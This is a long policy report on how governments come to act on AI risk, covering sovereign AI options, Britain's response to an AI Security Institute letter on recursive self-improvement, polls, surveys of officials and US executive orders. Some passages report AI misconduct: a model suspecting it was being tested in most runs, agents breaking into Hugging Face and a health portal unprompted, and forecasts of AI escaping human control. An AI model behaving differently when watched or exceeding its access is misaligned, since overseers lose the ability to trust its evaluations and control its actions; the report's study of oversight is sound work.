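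"Sovereign AI" usually means AI that a country can run under its own control. If Canada wanted sovereign AI for a disability agent, it would have roughly four options.

| Arrangement | Data reaching another state | Hidden or slanted behaviour | Foreign use against citizens | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American model on the supplier's servers | Possible | Possible | Possible | Could be immediate |
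| Copy of an American model in a Canadian-owned data centre | Much less likely | Possible | Less likely | Copy may keep working; updates could stop |
| Open-weight model in a Canadian-owned data centre | Much less likely | Possible | Less likely | Nobody can recall the copy; updates could stop |
| Model trained and run in Canada | Much less likely | Canadian developers have most control | Less likely | Foreign chip supplies could stop |

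Owning a data centre gives Canada little protection if the agent still sends every claim to a model in the United States. The supplier would have to install a copy of the model on site, as Anthropic does for the Pentagon, and the US government could forbid that. Canada would probably have to import the specialised chips too. An export ban could prevent Canada from replacing or adding to its chips, though it would not switch off those already installed.

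An open-weight model gives more protection. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on servers it controlled, without using the Chinese companies' services. A Canadian department could do the same and keep its claimants' records in Canada. But the model would still have its slant and any weakness to hijacking. Ticong notes that the slant persists when people run DeepSeek locally.

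The department would also have to provide more of its own safeguards. CAISI warns that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can bypass its built-in protections. GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved developing software attacks.

Canada would also give up some capability. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026, and CAISI rated it about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That gap might not matter for reading benefit forms, but it would matter more for cyber defence, where officials want to find flaws before attackers do. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

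Training a competitive model in Canada would avoid some of these problems, but the cost is hard for one country to justify. The countries in Carney's coalition could share it. However, Canada would then depend on its partners, and an alliance doesn't rule out an order like the one in June, which came from an ally.

A government system would also not protect Canadians who use foreign chatbots at home. The promised privacy law might help them, but only if foreign companies obeyed it when their home governments demanded the data. A wholly Canadian system would not prevent abuse by Canada's own government. The Australian government, for example, raised unlawful debts against its own citizens through Robodebt.

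A cheaper option for the disability agent would be to use the strongest American model in normal times and keep an open-weight model on standby, tested on the same past claims. Canada could then continue processing claims if the US government issued another order like the one in June. Claimants' medical records would still go to an American company while the American model was in use.

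## How leaders come to be concerned

A standby AI model costs money even in years when nobody cuts off the main one, so a government will pay for it only if someone has convinced its leader that a cut-off could happen. Leaders must also be convinced of a danger before their governments will pay for better testing or stronger monitoring. Most presidents and prime ministers cannot examine an AI model themselves, so they learn about its dangers from official advisers, news of incidents, the companies that make it, campaigners and voters. Two American presidents also each watched a film about a dangerous computer before signing new rules.

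### Britain in November 2026

In Britain, several of these influences reached Prime Minister Andy Burnham within about a week. He had taken office in July and appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, according to Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. On November 28, Burnham spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace worried them and what governments should do.

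The AI Security Institute's (2026) four-page letter to Burnham is dated the next day. On Monday Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and warned that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

One of those MPs, Liam Byrne, published their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham told him the warning had come from conversations with the AI companies, from AISI and from other leaders. He added that people in the companies were themselves asking for intervention.

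### What the institute's letter said

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote the letter, and Self (2026) quotes its main points in *Burnham*. They wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If the trend continues, they warned, it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, in the extreme case with little or no human involvement. They "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI's capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

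The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains the feedback loop behind this. More capable AI can do more of the research, which can produce more capable AI. But people still set the research priorities and judge the results, and the primer says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Some of the evidence comes from the institute's own tests. According to Woollacott's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026), the institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself doubled every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then are improving even faster. With a five-month doubling time, task length grows more than fivefold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the older rate.

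*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Faisal also reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Any good behaviour in those runs is therefore less reassuring.

The letter's final point, and the hardest for a leader to handle, is that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration may become available only once the acceleration is under way. This is a good argument for acting early, because a leader who waits for proof may wait too long. But a year without such evidence could not refute the argument, since none may appear before the acceleration starts. A government can partly address this difficulty by asking for better evidence sooner, such as regular figures from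 every developer on the share of its research that AI does.

Advice of this kind persuades leaders because the institute tests models itself and has none to sell. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but say its main weakness is that no law requires companies to show it anything. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) covered reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Because the institute depends on companies' cooperation, it may know least about the most important models, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A safety institute also tends to gain money and influence when leaders worry. There is no sign that this incentive affected the letter, and the institute's directors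 would probably not have stressed their uncertainty if they had wanted to frighten Burnham.

The warning lost that uncertainty as it spread. Burnham read the words "remain highly uncertain" aloud to the MPs, but his office gave the press a quotation without them, in which the world "is approaching" a tipping point. The Straits Times then reported that, according to the letter, self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those are Burnham's own words, spoken between two quotations from the letter. A foreign minister who read only the news would have thought the British experts were more certain than they were.

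### The attack on the benefits department

Unlike a forecast, an incident has a date and victims. Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the DWP attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. By the next day, Woollacott was calling the attack "AI-fuelled".

Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, so the number of reports could be small. If the earlier months averaged one report each, seven in November would be enough. The true increase could be smaller than the reports suggest, because victims may look harder for signs of AI after a famous case, or larger if many victims never noticed the AI.

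Even if investigators confirm that AI played a part, the attack will be an example of misuse, which is weak evidence about whether AI systems could escape their developers' control. The breaches of Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal are much better evidence, because nobody told those agents to break in. Burnham spoke about the attack and self-improvement in the same answer, so a listener could easily have taken the attack as proof of self-improvement. Stronger cyber defences would help against both criminals and rogue agents, but they would not help a government find out how far a company had automated its own research.

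Worries about cyberattacks and about AI building itself were still being treated together on December 2. That day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). This is reasonable advice about cyberattacks, but it has no bearing on whether AI can build itself.

### New decisions and existing plans

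The Prime Minister's Office presented a long list of measures on November 30, and many of them were older than the letter.

| Area | Already under way | New on November 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | An AI minister attending cabinet | An AI committee, with Burnham in the chair |
| Money | £500 million in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review | None |
| Cyber security law | A bill with tougher rules for essential services | A promise to review whether the rules should cover government services |
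| Government defences | A National Cyber Action Plan, due on December 9 | An investigation of the DWP attack and a review of every department's defences |
| International standards | A September commitment to work on standards and put AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Four guardrails, the name "Manchester Compact", and an offer of AISI's expertise to other countries |

The £500 million pays for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI will get only part of it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It covers health, energy, water, data centres and IT contractors, but Burnham promised only to review whether it should also cover government services like the DWP's.

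The Manchester Compact is the agreement Burnham wants from the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Its first guardrail is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts check how developers manage those risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies. The fourth is that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

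These guardrails mainly address misalignment and misuse. None of them would stop a supplier or a foreign government from withdrawing a model, as the US government did in June. So far they are principles without legal force. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that the institute was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

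The letter probably did not cause the announcement on its own. Burnham had committed Britain to work on AI standards in a speech at the United Nations on September 22, and Byrne and his colleagues had published a report with similar principles about two weeks before the hearing. A government would also struggle to prepare four guardrails, a cabinet committee and a plan for the G20 in the day after the letter was dated. The letter and the calls seem to have mainly affected how urgently Burnham spoke. He told the MPs that he had noticed comments "from various quarters" pointing to a change in Britain's position, and that he had taken considerable advice before speaking. The DWP attack had a clearer effect, because without it there would have been no investigation and probably no sudden review of every department.

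### When companies warn about their own products

On September 12, well before Burnham called him, Amodei published a long essay warning that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Amodei wanted companies to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together to work on safety. Because one company could not achieve this alone, he also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with "authoritarian powers" such as China. Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

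President Trump called it "a hoax". He asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means using rules to protect an established company from newer rivals. Sacks added that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He also said Amodei's motives were not purely altruistic, because AI companies could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

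Trump thought the rules would ruin the leading companies, while Sacks thought they would protect them. Who is right depends on the rule. An expensive licence would hardly affect OpenAI but might stop a start-up, so Sacks's suspicion would be fair if Amodei had asked for one. A limit on how fast the most advanced models may improve would restrict the leaders first, though a joint slowdown would also benefit them by sparing them the cost of racing while they are ahead.

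If Trump is right about the effect, his question counts against his own conclusion. People usually find a warning more believable when it harms the speaker's own interests. A cigarette company would deserve far more trust if it said smoking caused cancer than if it said smoking was harmless.

Sacks's point about liability has a similar problem. Fear of lawsuits may well be one of Amodei's motives, and that would make him less admirable, but it doesn't make the danger less likely. A company fears being sued over a catastrophic cyberattack only if it thinks its product could help cause one.

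Leaders can also ask whether anyone else can check the claim. Amodei's forecast has a date, so by September 2027 it should be fairly clear whether agents have become that capable. Some evidence already doesn't depend on a company's word. Hugging Face, for instance, detected the July break-in itself. Outsiders have a much harder time verifying how much of its research a company has handed to AI, which is why Burnham's third guardrail matters.

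The companies are most open to criticism over their own conduct. On September 12, Amodei asked for outside scrutiny. Within two weeks, Anthropic was reported to have refused, for the second time in a month, to give AISI a new model to test. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) accused the company of racing towards the thing it warns about.

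Amodei answers the charge of racing by saying that a company that stops alone falls behind. This is consistent with his call for a joint slowdown, though also very convenient for him. His answer does not explain why a company that wants scrutiny would withhold a model from a government tester. A political leader who sees hypocrisy behind a warning has good reason to seek confirmation from someone else, even though the hypocrisy does not make the warning false.

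The same tests apply to people who say there is nothing to fear, and their interests do not prove them wrong either. Trump called the warnings a hoax during a phone call with Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang, who considers the risks overblown, heads Nvidia, which designs the chips that AI developers use and would probably sell fewer of them in a slowdown. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead of China and has tied his presidency to AI's success.

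A leader can also believe a warning about AI without supporting the policy proposed in response. A leader who accepts that agents may soon be able to take over much of the internet could conclude that governments should limit the most advanced models, or that they should spend heavily on defence and let development continue. Company executives know a great deal about what their models can do, but they have no special authority on which policy a country should choose.

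### Campaigners and voters

Campaigners usually reach a leader through other politicians. The group ControlAI wants governments to recognise "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people, as a threat to national and global security. By July 2026 more than 125 British lawmakers had backed its campaign, according to Ahmed. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign in Britain. The group also works in Germany, Canada and the United States.

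With a list of names like this, an MP who might feel foolish warning alone about the end of human control can do so more comfortably alongside a hundred colleagues. But signing a statement is easy, and the House of Commons alone has 650 members. A short statement can also bring together people who want different things. Berger wants official recognition of the threat and serious investment in Britain's own AI, because the country relies completely on American and Chinese models. She could get both, but a British frontier model would add another competitor to the race that worries her.

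Campaigners choose evidence that supports their case. Berger complained that she had to scroll a long way through the news to find the Hugging Face breach, and said such dangers should be "front and center". The breach did deserve more attention, but a leader who hears about AI mainly from ControlAI will hear much more about breaches than about agents that did their work without trouble.

It is hard to say how much the campaign influenced Burnham. Berger welcomed Burnham's appointment of an AI minister to the cabinet as significant, but others besides ControlAI had also wanted more attention to AI. When Burnham told Byrne where his warning came from, he did not mention campaigners. They may still have influenced him through MPs who had heard from them and then asked him questions, but such influence rarely leaves much evidence.

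Voters influence leaders more directly, and leaders can use polls to learn, within limits, what voters want. The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that polls the public on AI, ran its own survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach, and published the results as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). 86% of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, including 83% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%.

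The figure for the off switch is the least informative, because the institute did not explain how the switch would work or what it would cost, and few people seem likely to object to one. Support was lower for particular policies, at 71% for mandatory testing before release and 59% for national security testing of the most capable models. Voters under 35 were less supportive than older voters, and only half of them preferred required government reviews to voluntary ones.

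The options also affected the answers. The option favouring standards mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the alternative left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An opponent of regulation might have written an alternative that mentioned, for example, medicines that new rules could delay. When the institute offered only a ban or no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but most voters preferred standards to a ban when they had that option. A campaigner could therefore mislead people by accurately quoting the 63% as support for a ban.

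The AI Policy Institute surveyed volunteers from online panels and weighted their answers to match the electorate. This is common practice, but weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who join panels and people who don't. It helps to compare polls whose sponsors have different aims. In 2025, Gallup surveyed Americans with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to out-compete China. In that survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. The similar answer makes it less likely that the institute's aims shaped its result.

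Neither result shows how many people would change their vote over AI. Someone can want safety standards and still vote based on prices or immigration, so a leader could ignore a very large majority without losing an election.

### Films and demonstrations

The best-known story about a film changing policy is about Ronald Reagan. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells it in *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyber conflict. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, thinks he is playing a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later, at a White House meeting about other matters, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984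 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications.

The film led the president to ask a question, which led to an inquiry. It is less clear that the inquiry led to the directive, because the directive came about fifteen months later and officials had been working on the subject for years. Jimmy Carter had signed a directive on protecting telecommunications in 1977, and the Pentagon had set up a computer security centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981. The computer scientist Willis Ware had warned about the weaknesses of shared computers as early as 1967. Vessey could confirm the danger quickly because specialists already understood it. Without *WarGames*, Reagan might have signed a similar directive later, or a weaker one, but the government would probably still have done something.

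The film also didn't help anyone decide what the policy should be. NSDD-145 gave the NSA a leading role that extended to sensitive information in civilian agencies. Many in Congress thought this gave a spy agency too much power, and in 1987 Congress passed a law that made a civilian standards body responsible for most of the systems that held this information.

A film may have added to Joe Biden's concern about AI. In October 2023 he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Associated Press reported at the time that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is an AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

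Reed's remark leaves open whether Biden was worried before the film, but the dates suggest that his officials were. The White House published a blueprint for an AI "bill of rights" in October 2022 and summoned the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. The film opened in American cinemas on July 12. Nine days later the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said that it was already developing an executive order. Unlike Reagan, who put his question to Vessey, Biden is not known to have left the film and asked for something that his staff were not already doing. To show that the film mattered, a historian would need a draft of the order that changed after Biden saw it, or an official who remembered him bringing the date forward. Trump revoked the order soon after returning to office in January 2025.

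Biden had also seen demonstrations of real technology. Reed said that the president had looked at AI-made pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. A demonstration is better evidence than a film because it shows something a machine can actually do. But whether it is alarming or impressive, it is a poor guide to how often the machine does it, because the presenter picks an example that works. If a supplier shows the minister an agent handling one difficult disability claim perfectly, the minister should choose the next claim for the agent to handle.

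## What officials say when surveyed

Most people who buy, use or regulate AI for a government never give a speech about it. Researchers have surveyed some of them, including security officials, legislators and local politicians, and have run experiments on how people respond to advice from an AI system. The surveys show that worry about AI extends well beyond presidents and prime ministers. They are less reliable for estimating how many officials are worried, because most of the surveys depend on who chose to reply.

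### National security practitioners in 2026

The most detailed recent survey comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. IST sent 350 invitations, through its professional networks and at the suggestion of earlier participants. The survey had more than 70 questions, and 111 people completed it. IST offered each of them $150. All were based in the United States, and 87% were serving or former government officials, with a median of ten years' service. The officials included former under secretaries and retired generals.

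This is a reasonable way to reach a group that rarely answers surveys, but it can't show what American security officials in general believe. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who already think AI is important are more likely to know IST and to spend 30 to 50 minutes on its questions. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, wants a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

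The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, and Hugging Face announced its breach the next day. In IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said she was sure the recent incidents "would have influenced the results". If so, the survey probably understates how worried the same people are now.

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median forecast for AI that significantly surpasses people in all fields was 2038, although twenty respondents said this would never happen.

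The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was little agreement. IST has sometimes misdescribed this result. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that at the launch event, Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control in that time, although at least half of them put the chance at 33% or less. IST's web page *AI and the Future of National Security* wrongly states that 33% of respondents expected this to happen, when 33% was the median probability they gave.

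The web page also describes the scenario as one with "no way to regain" control, while the full report's results mention only AI operating outside human control. The difference matters because someone who pictured a few days of unauthorised hacking would reasonably give a much higher probability than someone who pictured a permanent escape.

Respondents were asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and how much of that risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both questions, and 61% of those 56 put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. About 25 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, 9 chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower one. The nine who chose the same range might have thought the risk slightly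 below their limit. The report's foreword calls the 61% a majority of respondents, but they are about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the 111.

An even smaller group of 42 respondents, mostly cybersecurity experts, answered an optional section about an AI system exceeding its intended scope in cyberspace. None was highly confident that its operators could regain control, and 48% said it depended entirely on how they had built the system. The latter answer fits the incidents of 2026, in which much depended on what the agents could access and who was monitoring them.

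### Their threats and red lines

When IST asked for the top three AI threats to American security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%, followed by cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI, at 39% each. A president could accurately say that security experts were worried about AI, but making an AI benefits agent more trustworthy would not address their most common concern.

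In written answers, some respondents called current models too unreliable to use without detailed human checking. Others said that officials who lack technical skills have to trust suppliers' claims without being able to verify them. Cybersecurity Dive highlighted the resulting fear of regulatory capture in its coverage of the survey.

Respondents were more divided on policy than the title of the press release suggests. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only about three more people favoured safety than speed, which is some evidence that IST did not simply recruit people who agreed with its sponsor.

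They agreed much more about nuclear weapons. IST asked which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No AI starting military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
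| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

The two least popular measures are close to the restrictions that Anthropic refused to give up in its dispute with the Pentagon. A majority of these practitioners supported both, but nearly half did not, even though the group probably worries about AI more than most officials do. The margin is too small to give either side's position much support. Anthropic's surveillance restriction also covered only Americans, so it might have drawn more support than a general one.

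Either 74% or 79% of respondents (the report gives both figures) rated model testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic risks, compared with 44% for international coordination. Only 10% wanted developers to prioritize AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which roughly describes the agents the leading companies now sell.

### Politicians before 2025

The best sample of American politicians is several years old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of randomly sampled elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The first received 524 complete responses in spring 2022, and the second received 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys.

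Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, but the difference between the parties' increases was not statistically significant. The researchers surveyed different people each time, so they could not tell whether any particular official had changed their mind.

ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out others. Officials' views on individual rules did not noticeably change. Across both years, 80% supported stricter data privacy rules and 72% supported regulation to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. Fewer supported stricter requirements on AI in judicial decisions (55%) or checking hiring systems for bias (52%). Each official saw only five of the fifteen proposals, so each figure is based on about a third of the sample.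 More than half of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

British MPs were no more confident when YouGov surveyed 108 of them in May 2023 for Appraise, a network of AI policy and advocacy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter, in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*, writes that just 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, with almost no difference between Conservative and Labour MPs.

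MPs' trust also depended on the task. Carter reports in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* that 57% were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam or fraud, while 46% were uncomfortable with it deciding credit scores and insurance premiums.

Both surveys predate the events of 2025 and 2026, so respondents could not have had in mind an AI agent breaking into a health portal or the US government cutting off its allies. Britain has also elected a new parliament since the surveys.

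A newer survey, an anonymous poll of Ohio's state legislators in March 2026, received only 40 replies, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Most respondents used AI in their own work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. Among Democrats, 73% wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to do it. Republicans preferred the states, by 40% to 28%. These percentages fit a group of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which case the 7% is one Democrat.

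### From an answer to a vote

Legislators who say in a survey that AI needs regulation may still vote against bills to regulate it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, compared state legislators' opinions with what happened to bills. They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and heard from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

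Agreement between the parties can break down over details. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties passed a law requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review their video interviews. An amendment two years later covered employers that relied solely on AI to choose whom to interview in person, and required them to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it included no enforcement provisions.

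In Idaho, an early version of a bill would have required proof that the software courts use to assess defendants before trial was free from bias. After opponents disputed that there was a racial bias problem, the sponsor agreed to concentrate on transparency. The legislature then unanimously passed a version that opened the software's records to the public but no longer required the proof. A survey question about "regulating AI" would not have distinguished between the two versions.

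Colorado's legislators split along party lines in 2021 over a bill on insurers' use of AI. The next year, some of the Republicans who had spoken against it supported limits on facial recognition. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that the witnesses may help explain the difference, since academics testified for the facial recognition bill, while insurance associations had opposed the earlier one. Their case studies cover only bills that became law, so they provide less evidence about the disagreements that stop a bill.

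Department policy is another reason officials may act differently from how they answer. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Almost half of the IST respondents with government experience had worked at the Pentagon. IST promised them confidentiality, which probably made their answers more honest, but an official who privately disagrees with the strategy still has to carry it out. A confidential survey cannot show whether that official would object in a meeting.

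### How people respond to AI advice

Surveys are also weak evidence of what officials do when an AI system gives them an answer. Officials may accept it too readily (automation bias) or reject it when they should accept it (algorithm aversion). Either mistake can kill people. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated identification systems, and its operators' habit of deferring to them, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

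For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how much testing and training they said the adviser had received. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little experience tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. If officials follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make some of them worse at using AI.

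These participants did not have to be officials. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute, because relatively junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. The later study gives some reason to doubt this. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited all 529 students on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the experiment in return for a tiny amount of course credit. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets showed less automation bias and were better at judging when to rely on the algorithm.

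Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The cadets were all American, while the comparison group came from nine countries. The public also took the test at least about two years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot. By Horowitz and Kahn's own account, more experience with AI could have improved the cadets' judgement regardless of their education at West Point.

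Cadets are also still students, and a 12-minute survey cannot reproduce a battle or a backlogged benefits office. The caseworker's situation may be harder in one respect, because an agent that is right 98% of the time could be the hardest kind to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

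The minister could measure this directly. In a trial on old claims, the department could mix recommendations it knows are wrong with the agent's correct ones, then count how many wrong ones caseworkers accept and how many correct ones they reject.

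## How concern becomes policy in the United States

A government can worry about a technology for years without doing anything about it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain what finally makes governments act, drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s.

Kingdon found that a subject rises to the top of a government's agenda when a problem, a proposal and a political opening coincide. Officials have to see a condition as a problem they should solve, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists need to have a proposal ready, since nobody has time to develop one during a crisis. The politics also have to be favourable, perhaps because of a new president, a change in the public mood or an approaching election. These moments, which Kingdon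 called policy windows, tend to be short. Supporters of a proposal have often had it since before the problem arose and have been waiting for a problem it could solve.

The Trump administration's record in 2026 is a good test of this account. It adopted three very different measures on frontier models in under four months: an executive order on June 2, an export-control order on June 12 and an accord with AI companies on September 29.

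### From revocation to the AI Action Plan

Trump began by removing rules, revoking Biden's 2023 order on AI on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In July he launched his AI Action Plan at an event in Washington that Fortune (2025) described as a "victory lap" for people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

Most of the Plan concerns cutting regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI, but in a passage on control the White House acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The White House recommended a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, to understand models' inner workings, keep AI systems under control and make them resistant to attack.

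In Kingdon's terms, officials had noticed a condition but did not yet treat it as a problem that called for rules. The Plan left developers free to release what they liked. The same concern reappeared in a June 2026 national security memorandum. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the memorandum directed agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable". These instructions apply to the government's own use of AI and do not specify what a company must do before it sells a model to everyone else.

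### The executive order of June 2

Anthropic's Mythos model did much to change the administration's mind. The company had announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the model helped inspire a draft order on AI safety. Officials could expect other developers to build similar models before long, so they had limited time to act.

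They also had a proposal, which resembled the policy Trump had abolished. PPC Land, a trade publication, called the result "a full circle, completed in 17 months". But political concerns nearly stopped the order. The White House had invited technology executives to a signing on May 21, but Trump cancelled it because he feared the order would get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

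Senior aides then persuaded Trump that he could not put off a framework indefinitely, according to two officials cited in *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He signed a version with a 30-day limit on June 2, without a ceremony. The aides fit Kingdon's description of policy entrepreneurs, people who keep promoting a proposal and trim it until somebody powerful will accept it.

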